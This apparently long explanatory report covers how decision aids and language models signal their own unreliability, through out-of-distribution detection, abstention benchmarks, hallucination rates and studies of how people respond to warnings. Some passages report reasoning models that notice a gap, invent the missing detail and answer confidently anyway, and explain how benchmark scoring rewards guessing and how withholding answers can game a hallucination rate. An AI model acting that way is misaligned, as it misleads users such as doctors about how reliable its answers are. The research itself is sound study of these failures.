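Cohen's safeguard was to make people list the ways they could be wrong. The interviewer tells an analyst that an infallible crystal ball shows the conclusion is false even though the evidence is true, and asks the analyst to explain how. The interviewer then says the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation, and the analyst has to find another. One analyst who had given a conclusion a probability of 100% later named eight exceptions, with an average probability of 31%.

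This method could have helped the designers of the chest-infection aid. If they had asked a doctor why a patient with neither infection might have a fever, a raised white-cell count and a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor would probably soon have mentioned a blood clot. Laskey suggests attaching such exceptions, called rebuttals, to the parts of a network that they would invalidate, so that the system can check for them. Cohen's programs normally assume that exceptions are false until the evidence conflicts, which would not happen for the patient with the clot. An aid would therefore have to ask about the most dangerous exceptions every time, or list them beside its recommendation.

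### Detecting faults that nobody has described

Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, applied the conflict measure to a coal-fired power plant. The plant's engineers found it hard to list the possible faults or describe how each would affect the sensors, and faults were too rare to learn from. Nielsen and Jensen therefore built a network that modelled only normal operation, using 9,600 sets of sensor readings.

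They then analysed a recording of a real fault without knowing when it had occurred. The conflict became positive at the 1,136th set of readings and stayed so. The engineers later told them that a pipe carrying coal into the plant had clogged between the 1,100th and the 1,144th. The network had no variable for a clogged pipe, so the program attributed the conflict to the sensor for water in the coal. A flag can therefore reveal a case the model does not cover, even when the program cannot identify the cause.

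A threshold of zero did not always work. Sensors in a plant rise and fall together, so the conflict score averaged about −20 during normal operation in this recording. A few contradictory readings may leave it well below zero. In simulated data from an oil facility, the score stayed negative during every fault, so Nielsen and Jensen looked for sudden rises instead. Large leaks and serious fouling in the cooling system stood out clearly, but two small leaks and a moderate case of fouling caused no significant change. Harmless changes in the power plant's load also made the score jump.

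These results suggest that the measure works best for large leaks, which will probably become obvious soon anyway, and less well for small ones, where an operator could use more help.

### Applicability domains

The power plant's network was trained only on data from operation at 90% to 100% of full load, so in another test Nielsen and Jensen left out the readings taken before the plant reached that range. Chemists similarly define an applicability domain for models that use a compound's molecular properties to predict whether it is toxic. This domain is the range of compounds for which they consider the predictions reliable. Regulators also use these domains when they assess such predictions.

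The simplest domain is the range of each property in the training data. Suppose the training compounds have molecular weights from 100 to 500 and fat-solubility scores from 0 to 5, but all those heavier than 400 have scores above 3. A new compound with a weight of 450 and a score of 0.5 is within both ranges, yet the training data contain no similar compound. A stricter rule measures how far the new compound is from the most similar training compounds and triggers a warning if the distance is too large.

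Both rules can use only the properties that the designers recorded. If a compound is toxic because of a chemical group that those properties don't capture, it may look identical to a harmless one in the training data. Either rule, if applied to the chest-infection aid, would place the patient with the clot in the middle of the domain, since his combination of findings is the most common one.

### Unfamiliar inputs to neural networks

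Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. The task is to recognise inputs from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of an animal that a network never learned to classify. FERL, the rule learner that can abstain, gives unfamiliar cases a separate score for the same purpose.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes four families of detectors. The first uses the network's own outputs, for example by warning when its highest probability is low. The second estimates how common similar inputs were in training, which takes more computing and often works less well. The third measures an input's distance to the training examples, as chemists do. The fourth compresses an input, reconstructs it and checks how much has changed, on the assumption that a network reconstructs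 familiar inputs better. Garov and Chaudhuri write that detectors work "reasonably well in practice", but that most earlier theory was highly pessimistic.

The pessimism comes largely from theorems about whether a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest possible as its training data grow, whichever of the allowed kinds of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it meets. Fang and colleagues proved that detection, unlike ordinary classification, cannot meet this standard without assumptions about where the data come from.

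The first obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar kind of case. The patient with the clot has the same findings as many patients with a bacterial infection. Whether a detector should flag those findings depends on what share of the people with them have a clot, which cannot be learned from training records that include no clot patients. More records of infections would not help. In an experiment with overlapping inputs, Fang and colleagues trained a common type of detector on up to 25,000 examples, and its error did not approach the lowest possible level.

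Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Any finite set of training cases leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar input could fall into any of them. A detector that guarded against every possibility would have to flag almost everything. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar and the designer knows only that there is no overlap, no method can guarantee an average error below α × (1 − α). When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never warns anyone.

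The first paper also proved that, for one standard type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The chest-infection aid has just 16 possible inputs, but it has the overlap problem, so this result does not apply to it. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to the chance that a detector ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one. It reported similar impossibility results, so the difficulty does not come only from where the threshold is set.

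### Far from the training data and near it

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a version of the chemists' distance rule works if unfamiliar inputs are always at least a known distance from familiar ones. The detector draws a ball of that radius around every training example and flags any input outside all the balls. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. However, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size.

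Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data are harder to detect. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a program can still learn to detect them if, for example, familiar inputs gradually become rarer towards the edge of their region, with a known limit on how abruptly their frequency changes. It is not enough to assume only that the region has no holes or dents. In one of their examples, nearly all the familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle. A boundary drawn around any finite number of them leaves out almost all the rest, so the detector would flag nearly every ordinary case.

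These results show that detection, though impossible in general, is possible under the right assumptions, but the designer has to supply them. The ball method requires the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar examples, which can't be learned from familiar examples alone. A chemist may have good reason to think that compounds within some distance of each other behave alike, but a doctor has no such assurance about clots and infections. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the standard tests happen to have convenient properties. A good score on a test with very different inputs is therefore weak evidence that the detector will notice subtly different ones. People can also deliberately make an input look ordinary to a detector.

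### The flag can be wrong too

Each of these flags is itself a model whose assumptions can fail. The power plant's network flagged harmless load changes as trouble, and the distance rule fails if the designer picks the wrong distance. Laskey's formula requires a value for ε, the initial chance that a case is uncovered. If the findings are 1,000 times as likely when the model has failed, an ε of 1% gives a 91% chance that it has failed, while an ε of 0.01% gives a 9% chance. Designers can't count uncovered cases that nobody has recognised, so they may have little basis for choosing ε.

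Adding a second flag to check the first leaves the same problem, because the second flag needs its own assumptions. Laskey describes the same circularity in model revision, where calculating exactly whether to revise a model would require revising it first.

An imperfect flag still helps if the user is right more often than the aid on the cases it marks, and a hospital can check this against confirmed diagnoses. To find out what the flag misses, the hospital also needs to follow up a random sample of unflagged patients. If it confirms the diagnosis only for flagged patients, it will never discover that some of the others had blood clots.

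## How well do language models signal their own unreliability?

The checks described so far compare a new case with parts of the system that someone can inspect, such as a list of diseases, a table of probabilities or a set of training records. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts any text and can recommend almost anything, and most users see only its answer. A metarule for such a system has to use other signals, such as how sure the answer sounds, how probable its words were, how well repeated answers agree, or what happens inside the network. Designers can also train the model to withhold doubtful answers, so that users can treat abstention as a warning.

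### How sure the answer sounds

The easiest signal to obtain is the answer's wording, either a hedge such as "probably" or a percentage that the user asks for. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured the hedges that models add unprompted, and found them in only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The hedges therefore carried a little information, but a three-level scale of hedging had only a 56% chance of ranking a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one, compared with 50% for guessing.

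How useful a hedge is as a warning depends on the model's overall accuracy. In this study, 64% of hedged answers were wrong. But if a model that is right 95% of the time hedged its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this study, about 90% of its hedged answers would be right, and hardly any user would gain by ignoring them.

Asking models to state their confidence as a percentage has had mixed results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. It also cites one study in which further training improved stated confidence, and another in which models given the right prompt estimated their probability of being correct, with better calibration in larger models.

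### How probable the words were

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. If "pulmonary" had a probability of 50% and "embolism" then had 98%, the answer "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) had a probability of 49%. That is lower than the probability the model assigns to the diagnosis, because some of the other 51% goes to different wordings of it, such as "a clot in the lung". Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, whether or not they are true.

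Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because each option is a single letter. For each medical question, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) collects the model's stated confidence and the probability of the option it chose.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses token probabilities to check for missing information. A separate prompt gives the model the evidence so far and tells it not to solve the task, but to reply with A if the information is sufficient or S if it should seek more. A program then reads the probabilities of those two letters. One of the clinical tasks is to tell appendicitis from inflammation of the gallbladder, colon or pancreas. A metarule could warn the doctor whenever the probability of S was above, say, 30%. That probability would serve the same purpose as the same-decision probability, but it is not calculated from a list of possible test results, so someone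 would have to check it against cases in which the missing results later arrived.

### Ten answers to one question

Users who cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question several times. Suppose a doctor describes the patient with the blood clot to a language model, asks for the most likely cause ten times, and gets these answers:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 3 | Clot |
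| A blood clot in the lung | 2 | Clot |
| PE | 1 | Clot |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 2 | Bacterial infection |
| Pneumonia caused by bacteria | 1 | Bacterial infection |
| Heart failure | 1 | Heart failure |

The six wordings have three meanings, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

> entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p
>
> = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits

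Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of zero, and ten with different meanings would give 3.32 bits. If the program counted the six wordings instead of meanings, the entropy would be 2.45 bits, even if all six meant a blood clot and the model had given the same diagnosis ten times.

A second program groups the answers by comparing them in pairs and putting two together if each implies the other. It doesn't group "pneumonia" with "bacterial pneumonia", because pneumonia can also be viral. The designer has to decide which differences matter, and this one matters to a doctor choosing whether to give antibiotics.

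The entropy also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A higher temperature usually gives more varied answers, so 1.30 bits means little until someone has compared entropies with error rates at the same setting. The method also takes ten times as much computing as a single answer. If the model had answered "bacterial pneumonia" all ten times, the entropy would be zero and the doctor would get no warning. Similarly, neural networks trained from different starting values agreed on the same wrong diagnosis for some chest X-rays.

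### Changing the wording

Repeating a question word for word can fail to reveal that a model's advice depends on the phrasing. Suppose a model answers "yes" ten times each to "Should this patient get antibiotics?" and "Is it better to withhold antibiotics from this patient?" Each set of answers has an entropy of zero. Pooling the answers and grouping them by meaning gives ten recommendations for antibiotics and ten against, with an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

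One form of sensitivity analysis changes only the wording of a question. A metarule could put the question in several equivalent ways, group the answers by what they recommend, and warn the user if too many differ from the majority. The rewording must not add or remove information, because that could justify a different answer.

In a simple test of this kind, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) counts how many of 100 medical exam questions each model gets right in their original form and when shuffled. Equal totals would not prove that the answers are robust. If shuffling turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the total would stay the same even though at least 20 answers had changed. A developer who wants to flag individual answers has to count how many changed.

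### When the question leaves something out

Researchers have run much larger tests on missing information, the other trigger that Lehner and colleagues named. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so a reliable adviser would ask for it.

Their benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack essential details, and others contain a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. For example, "A box holds 12 eggs and a baker opens three boxes. How many eggs does she have?" would become "How many eggs does she have?"

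Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Meta's Llama. They measured how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions, counting caveats and requests for details as abstention. Abstention ranged from nearly all questions in one set with no known answers to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) did about equally well. A small Llama model graded the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time, so slight differences between models may reflect grading errors.

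Those models are now old, but newer ones had similar trouble. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't identify what they were about. When models answered these questions, they were wrong 52% of the time. They mentioned the gap or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 attempts (5.7%), though this count came from a search for set phrases and may have missed some. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% vs. 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

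Models are better at recognizing that they have no evidence than that a question is vague. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition entry that answers questions from documents. On 97 questions that the documents could not answer, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku said it did not know 79.4% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. But Claude scored only 0.34 on 78 underspecified questions, compared with 0.78 on answerable ones. The benchmark's creators had found low scores on such questions even when the prompt told models to ask for more information.

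### Medical questions with the right option removed

A common test of medical AI removes the right answer from a multiple-choice question. *When Confidence Fails* replaces it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counts any other choice as a hallucination, meaning an unsupported answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* uses two tests. One removes the right option and offers "None of the other answers is correct", and the other removes the case description and offers "There is not enough information to answer this question".

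The two versions test for different problems. A model given a list that omits the right diagnosis is like the chest-infection aid with the blood-clot patient. A model given no case description is more like the aid before the first patient's X-ray. *When Confidence Fails* offers "insufficient information" for the first problem, which could penalise a model that identifies the right diagnosis and detects that it is missing from the list.

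Both tests are also easier than ordinary use because they list the warning as an answer option. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* also tells models that an option may state that the answer is missing or the information insufficient. For open-ended questions, it checks whether the response acknowledges the gap, expresses doubt or asks for clarification. A judge must score these responses, and the paper reports that a model's apparent safety depends on whether the judge is a person or another model from the same company. Each condition has 100 questions, so a model that abstains on 50 of them could have a true abstention rate from about 40% to 60%.

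*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives models more choices. It reveals a clinical case a quarter at a time, and at each stage the model can diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician. After asking, it must either diagnose or defer. Earlier tests grouped asking and deferring together as "abstain", but the two call for different flags. The first chest-infection patient needs an X-ray, while the patient with the blood clot needs a doctor who looks beyond the aid.

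### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained from answering less often than the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, which should help them notice that a problem lacks a number. Yet their abstention rate was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

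The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. In some cases the model invented the missing detail and solved the resulting problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. Leading models solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. Two open models that the researchers trained further could recognise that a question lacked information, continue reasoning and still give a definite answer.

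A metarule could search a model's reasoning for doubts and pass them to the user. When Kirichenko and colleagues graded the reasoning as well as the answer, they found more expressions of uncertainty than when they graded the answer alone, but also more false alarms. The false alarms were worst for models like s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work whether or not anything is wrong.

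Designers can use probes to look for the same information inside the network. They run the model on questions already labelled answerable or unanswerable and record the activity of its artificial neurons. A simple method such as logistic regression then learns to predict the label from that activity. The resulting probe estimates the probability that a new question is unanswerable, whatever the model writes. A probe may fail on kinds of questions missing from the labelled examples, and only someone with access to the network's internal activity can use one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

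Kirichenko and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their tests, writing of a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". Some of their results fit the other view better. A prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without many more needless refusals, which would be hard to explain if the models could not tell the questions they should answer from those they should not. The researchers thought the prompt useful in practice but unlikely to solve the underlying problem.

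Training can have a similar effect. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. One example can hardly teach a model much about mathematics, so the failure to abstain seems to be at least partly a learned habit of always giving an answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 500 test questions from each of two benchmarks, one of which pairs solvable school mathematics problems with versions that lack a necessary fact. Rewarding models for efficient reasoning made them abstain more on incomplete problems.

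That is encouraging for missing information, which a careful reader can detect from the question. A complete question about an obscure fact is harder, because nothing in it shows whether the model will recall the fact correctly.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this second problem. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Models had no documents or search tools. They were instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining was better than being wrong.

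Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

> incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis describes this as a tendency to guess, but some of the wrong answers may come from false facts learned in training, and a flag for guesses would not necessarily catch those.

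A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. The next table shows what the published figures imply for 1,000 questions. It includes Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
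|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. The last column is more useful than the official hallucination rate for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

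Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Carbon, Fable gives 210 more right answers and 75 more wrong ones. If withheld answers are worth nothing to the user, Carbon is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. That threshold is lower for a user who can easily look up whatever the model withholds.

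A model can also lower its rate by refusing questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and withholds the other 380 answers. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 400 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 5%. If it also withheld 100 of its correct answers, the rate would fall to 20/500, or 4%, although the model would be less useful. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

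Gemini 4 Argon may have given up some right answers in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on the original version of the test, Argon had a rate of 15%. Its accuracy was 50%, five points below Google's much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Either Argon recalls fewer facts than its predecessor or it declines some questions it could have answered correctly. The test cannot show which, but a tester could find out by making Argon answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right.

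Argon's rate dropped from 15% to 4% within a month because the test changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised faulty ones and added others, so rates are comparable only within one version of the test. Carbon's rate also rises with more reasoning, from 4% at its medium setting to 11% at its high setting, which resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that more reasoning can mean less abstention. A warning threshold that a designer chose at one setting may not suit another.

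### Does scoring teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might answer when its instructions tell it to abstain. It compares language models to students who guess on a hard exam. The paper argues that during initial training on text, a model that cannot distinguish false statements from true ones will, for statistical reasons, produce some false ones. Later training and testing then perpetuate the problem, because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

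Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those, it scores 600. If it guesses, it scores 680 on average but also gives 320 wrong answers. Developers who choose the higher-scoring version will choose the one that guesses. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the average score to 360, below the 600 for abstaining.

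Chow's rule gives the general threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns zero, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above

> k ÷ (1 + k)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for declining to answer, a model with any chance of being right should guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few new hallucination tests will not help while the best-known tests still reward guesses, so testers should change how those tests are scored.

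*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It also describes how training on people's judgements of which answers are better encourages models to sound certain, because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing how benchmarks score answers would not remove that preference.

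Kirichenko and colleagues examined versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. As Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict, the model abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded it for answers that a program could verify as correct. But on questions with missing details, abstention fell most in the first stage, when the model learned from example conversations without being scored. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those conversations contained few incomplete questions. If so, better examples might help as much as better scoring.

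Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the remedy of penalizing wrong answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in the company's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines to answer the rest, one extra guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more than about 56% likely to be right. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, which counts only right answers.

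Developers have responded differently. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's large gain on the index to its lower hallucination rate, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra even though its rate rose from 50% to 59%. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, which makes both Astra models, so understanding the incentive evidently hasn't been enough to remove it. A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give fewer wrong answers if it is right more often. A model that answers 65% of questions correctly and has a 50% rate gets 17.5% wrong, while one that answers 75% correctly and has a 59% rate gets 14.8% wrong.

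New scoring can make a model more willing to abstain, but it works well only if the model has some signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model withheld half its answers at random, the rest would be wrong just as often as before. Gemini 4 Argon gives full answers to about half the questions, and about 96% of those answers are right. If it declined questions at random, it would be able to answer about 96% of the whole test correctly, far above the 79% that the most accurate model achieves. It must therefore be declining mostly questions it would have got wrong.

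## Do people act on warnings, and do they decide better?

A flag that separates good advice from bad can still fail to improve decisions, because users have to notice it, rely less on the flagged advice and then find a better answer. In the earlier example, flag A raised the number of right decisions from 700 to 780 in 1,000 if users got 60% of the flagged cases right. If they noticed only 80% of the flags and set the advice aside in only half of those cases, the gain would shrink from 80 decisions to about 32.

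Experiments reveal little about whether people notice warnings, because researchers usually make the warnings hard to miss. For example, in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) made 5,151 American AI users look at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The evidence on noticing comes mostly from hospitals and cockpits. Experiments are more useful for studying whether people act on warnings and whether they decide better.

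### Do people rely less on doubtful answers?

Many of the screenshots showed high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Warren and colleagues think the effect may have been weaker because participants only rated the answers and had no decision to make.

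The wording of a hedge can matter much more. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began with "I am sure it's". The figure was also 84% for "It's most likely", so a designer who used that phrase for a 60% probability would give users little warning.

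People rely on hedged answers far more when the answers come with an explanation and sources. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most of them also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of which were wrong. People who saw the plain answers agreed with them 81% of the time. Agreement was 75% in a group where half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". It was 78% when the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", and the difference between that and 81% could be due to chance.

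### Do their decisions improve?

The first-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 64% to 73%, probably by making them more cautious in general towards an AI that was wrong half the time. The hedges couldn't help people tell which answers to reject, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately attached them to right and wrong answers equally often. People who never saw the AI's answers did at least as well (74%), and 93% of them searched the web. General caution could lower accuracy with an AI that was usually right.

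More detailed displays of uncertainty have not produced better decisions either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used similar medical questions with 192 people in four groups. One group saw plain answers from a language model that was right half the time, and the others saw the same answers with uncertainty displayed in one of three ways:

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
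|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 73% | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, by about six points, whether its answers were right or wrong. Scores for each reasoning step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them clicked on links about 43% less often and searched the web about 28% less often than people who saw plain answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the displays helped little partly because they understated the uncertainty, since language models are often confident even when they are wrong.

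*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested disclaimers and highlighting with 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images. They answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The warnings reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve people's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing wrongly.

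An accurate warning may not help if users have no better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Changing the display can't solve the problem of cases that are hard for everyone.

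### Learning what a warning means

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then told them which colour an AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was. People had to say whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

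Over 50 trials with an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. They had, in effect, learned to treat a stated confidence of 70% as a warning. For another group, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low. That group's accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members never learned to use the confidence score well.

Participants had unusually good conditions for learning. They got feedback after every trial, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect user could have reached 97% accuracy. A doctor, by contrast, may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or not at all, and a model's developers may meanwhile release a new version whose confidence scores mean something different.

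### Should an aid show flagged advice or withhold it?

Withholding advice protects users from wrong advice but also deprives them of correct advice. Whether to withhold it depends on how strongly each kind affects them.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, measured how right and wrong advice affected people's decisions. Twenty-four volunteers, not selected for experience in air traffic control, each decided 2,400 times whether two simulated aircraft would come too close. For half of these decisions, they had advice from an aid that was right 90% of the time. Without advice, the volunteers were right 89% of the time. Right advice raised this to 94%, while wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Correct decisions took about 2.5 seconds after wrong advice and 2 seconds without advice.

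The researchers explained these results with a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up separately until one side reaches a threshold. In this model, advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed, rather than speeding it up for the answer it recommended. The volunteers therefore still needed evidence from the screen before they decided, but wrong advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the right answer. They also had good reason to be careful, because the bonus scheme penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice.

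Overall accuracy with the aid was 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 73%, or about 92%, which is better than either the volunteers or the aid alone. But right advice gained only five points and wrong advice cost 16, so showing the advice would pay only if it was right often enough:

> minimum accuracy of advice = loss from wrong advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)
>
> = 16 ÷ (5 + 16) = 76%

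An aid that is right 90% of the time passes this test on average but could easily fail it on the cases that a metarule flags. The 76% is only a rough guide, because people adjust to an aid's quality. A follow-up by Strickland and colleagues, *Automated decision aids* (2023), found that a 75% reliable aid had a smaller effect on people's choices.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, directly compared showing people information from the AI with withholding it. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred to a person on all 80 photographs, and its predictions were right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages.

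| | Without the AI's prediction | With the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

The notice alone worked best. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Adding the AI's prediction cancelled most of the benefit. Without the notice, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. By the same formula, the predictions would have been worth showing only if the AI was right on at least 63% of these photographs. Before the researchers balanced the set, the AI was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred on.

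In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that withholding an AI's advice had a drawback. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. An AI gave a separate score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the AI hid the scores most likely to mislead (89% of the hidden scores were wrong) and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions with these misleading scores.

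| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

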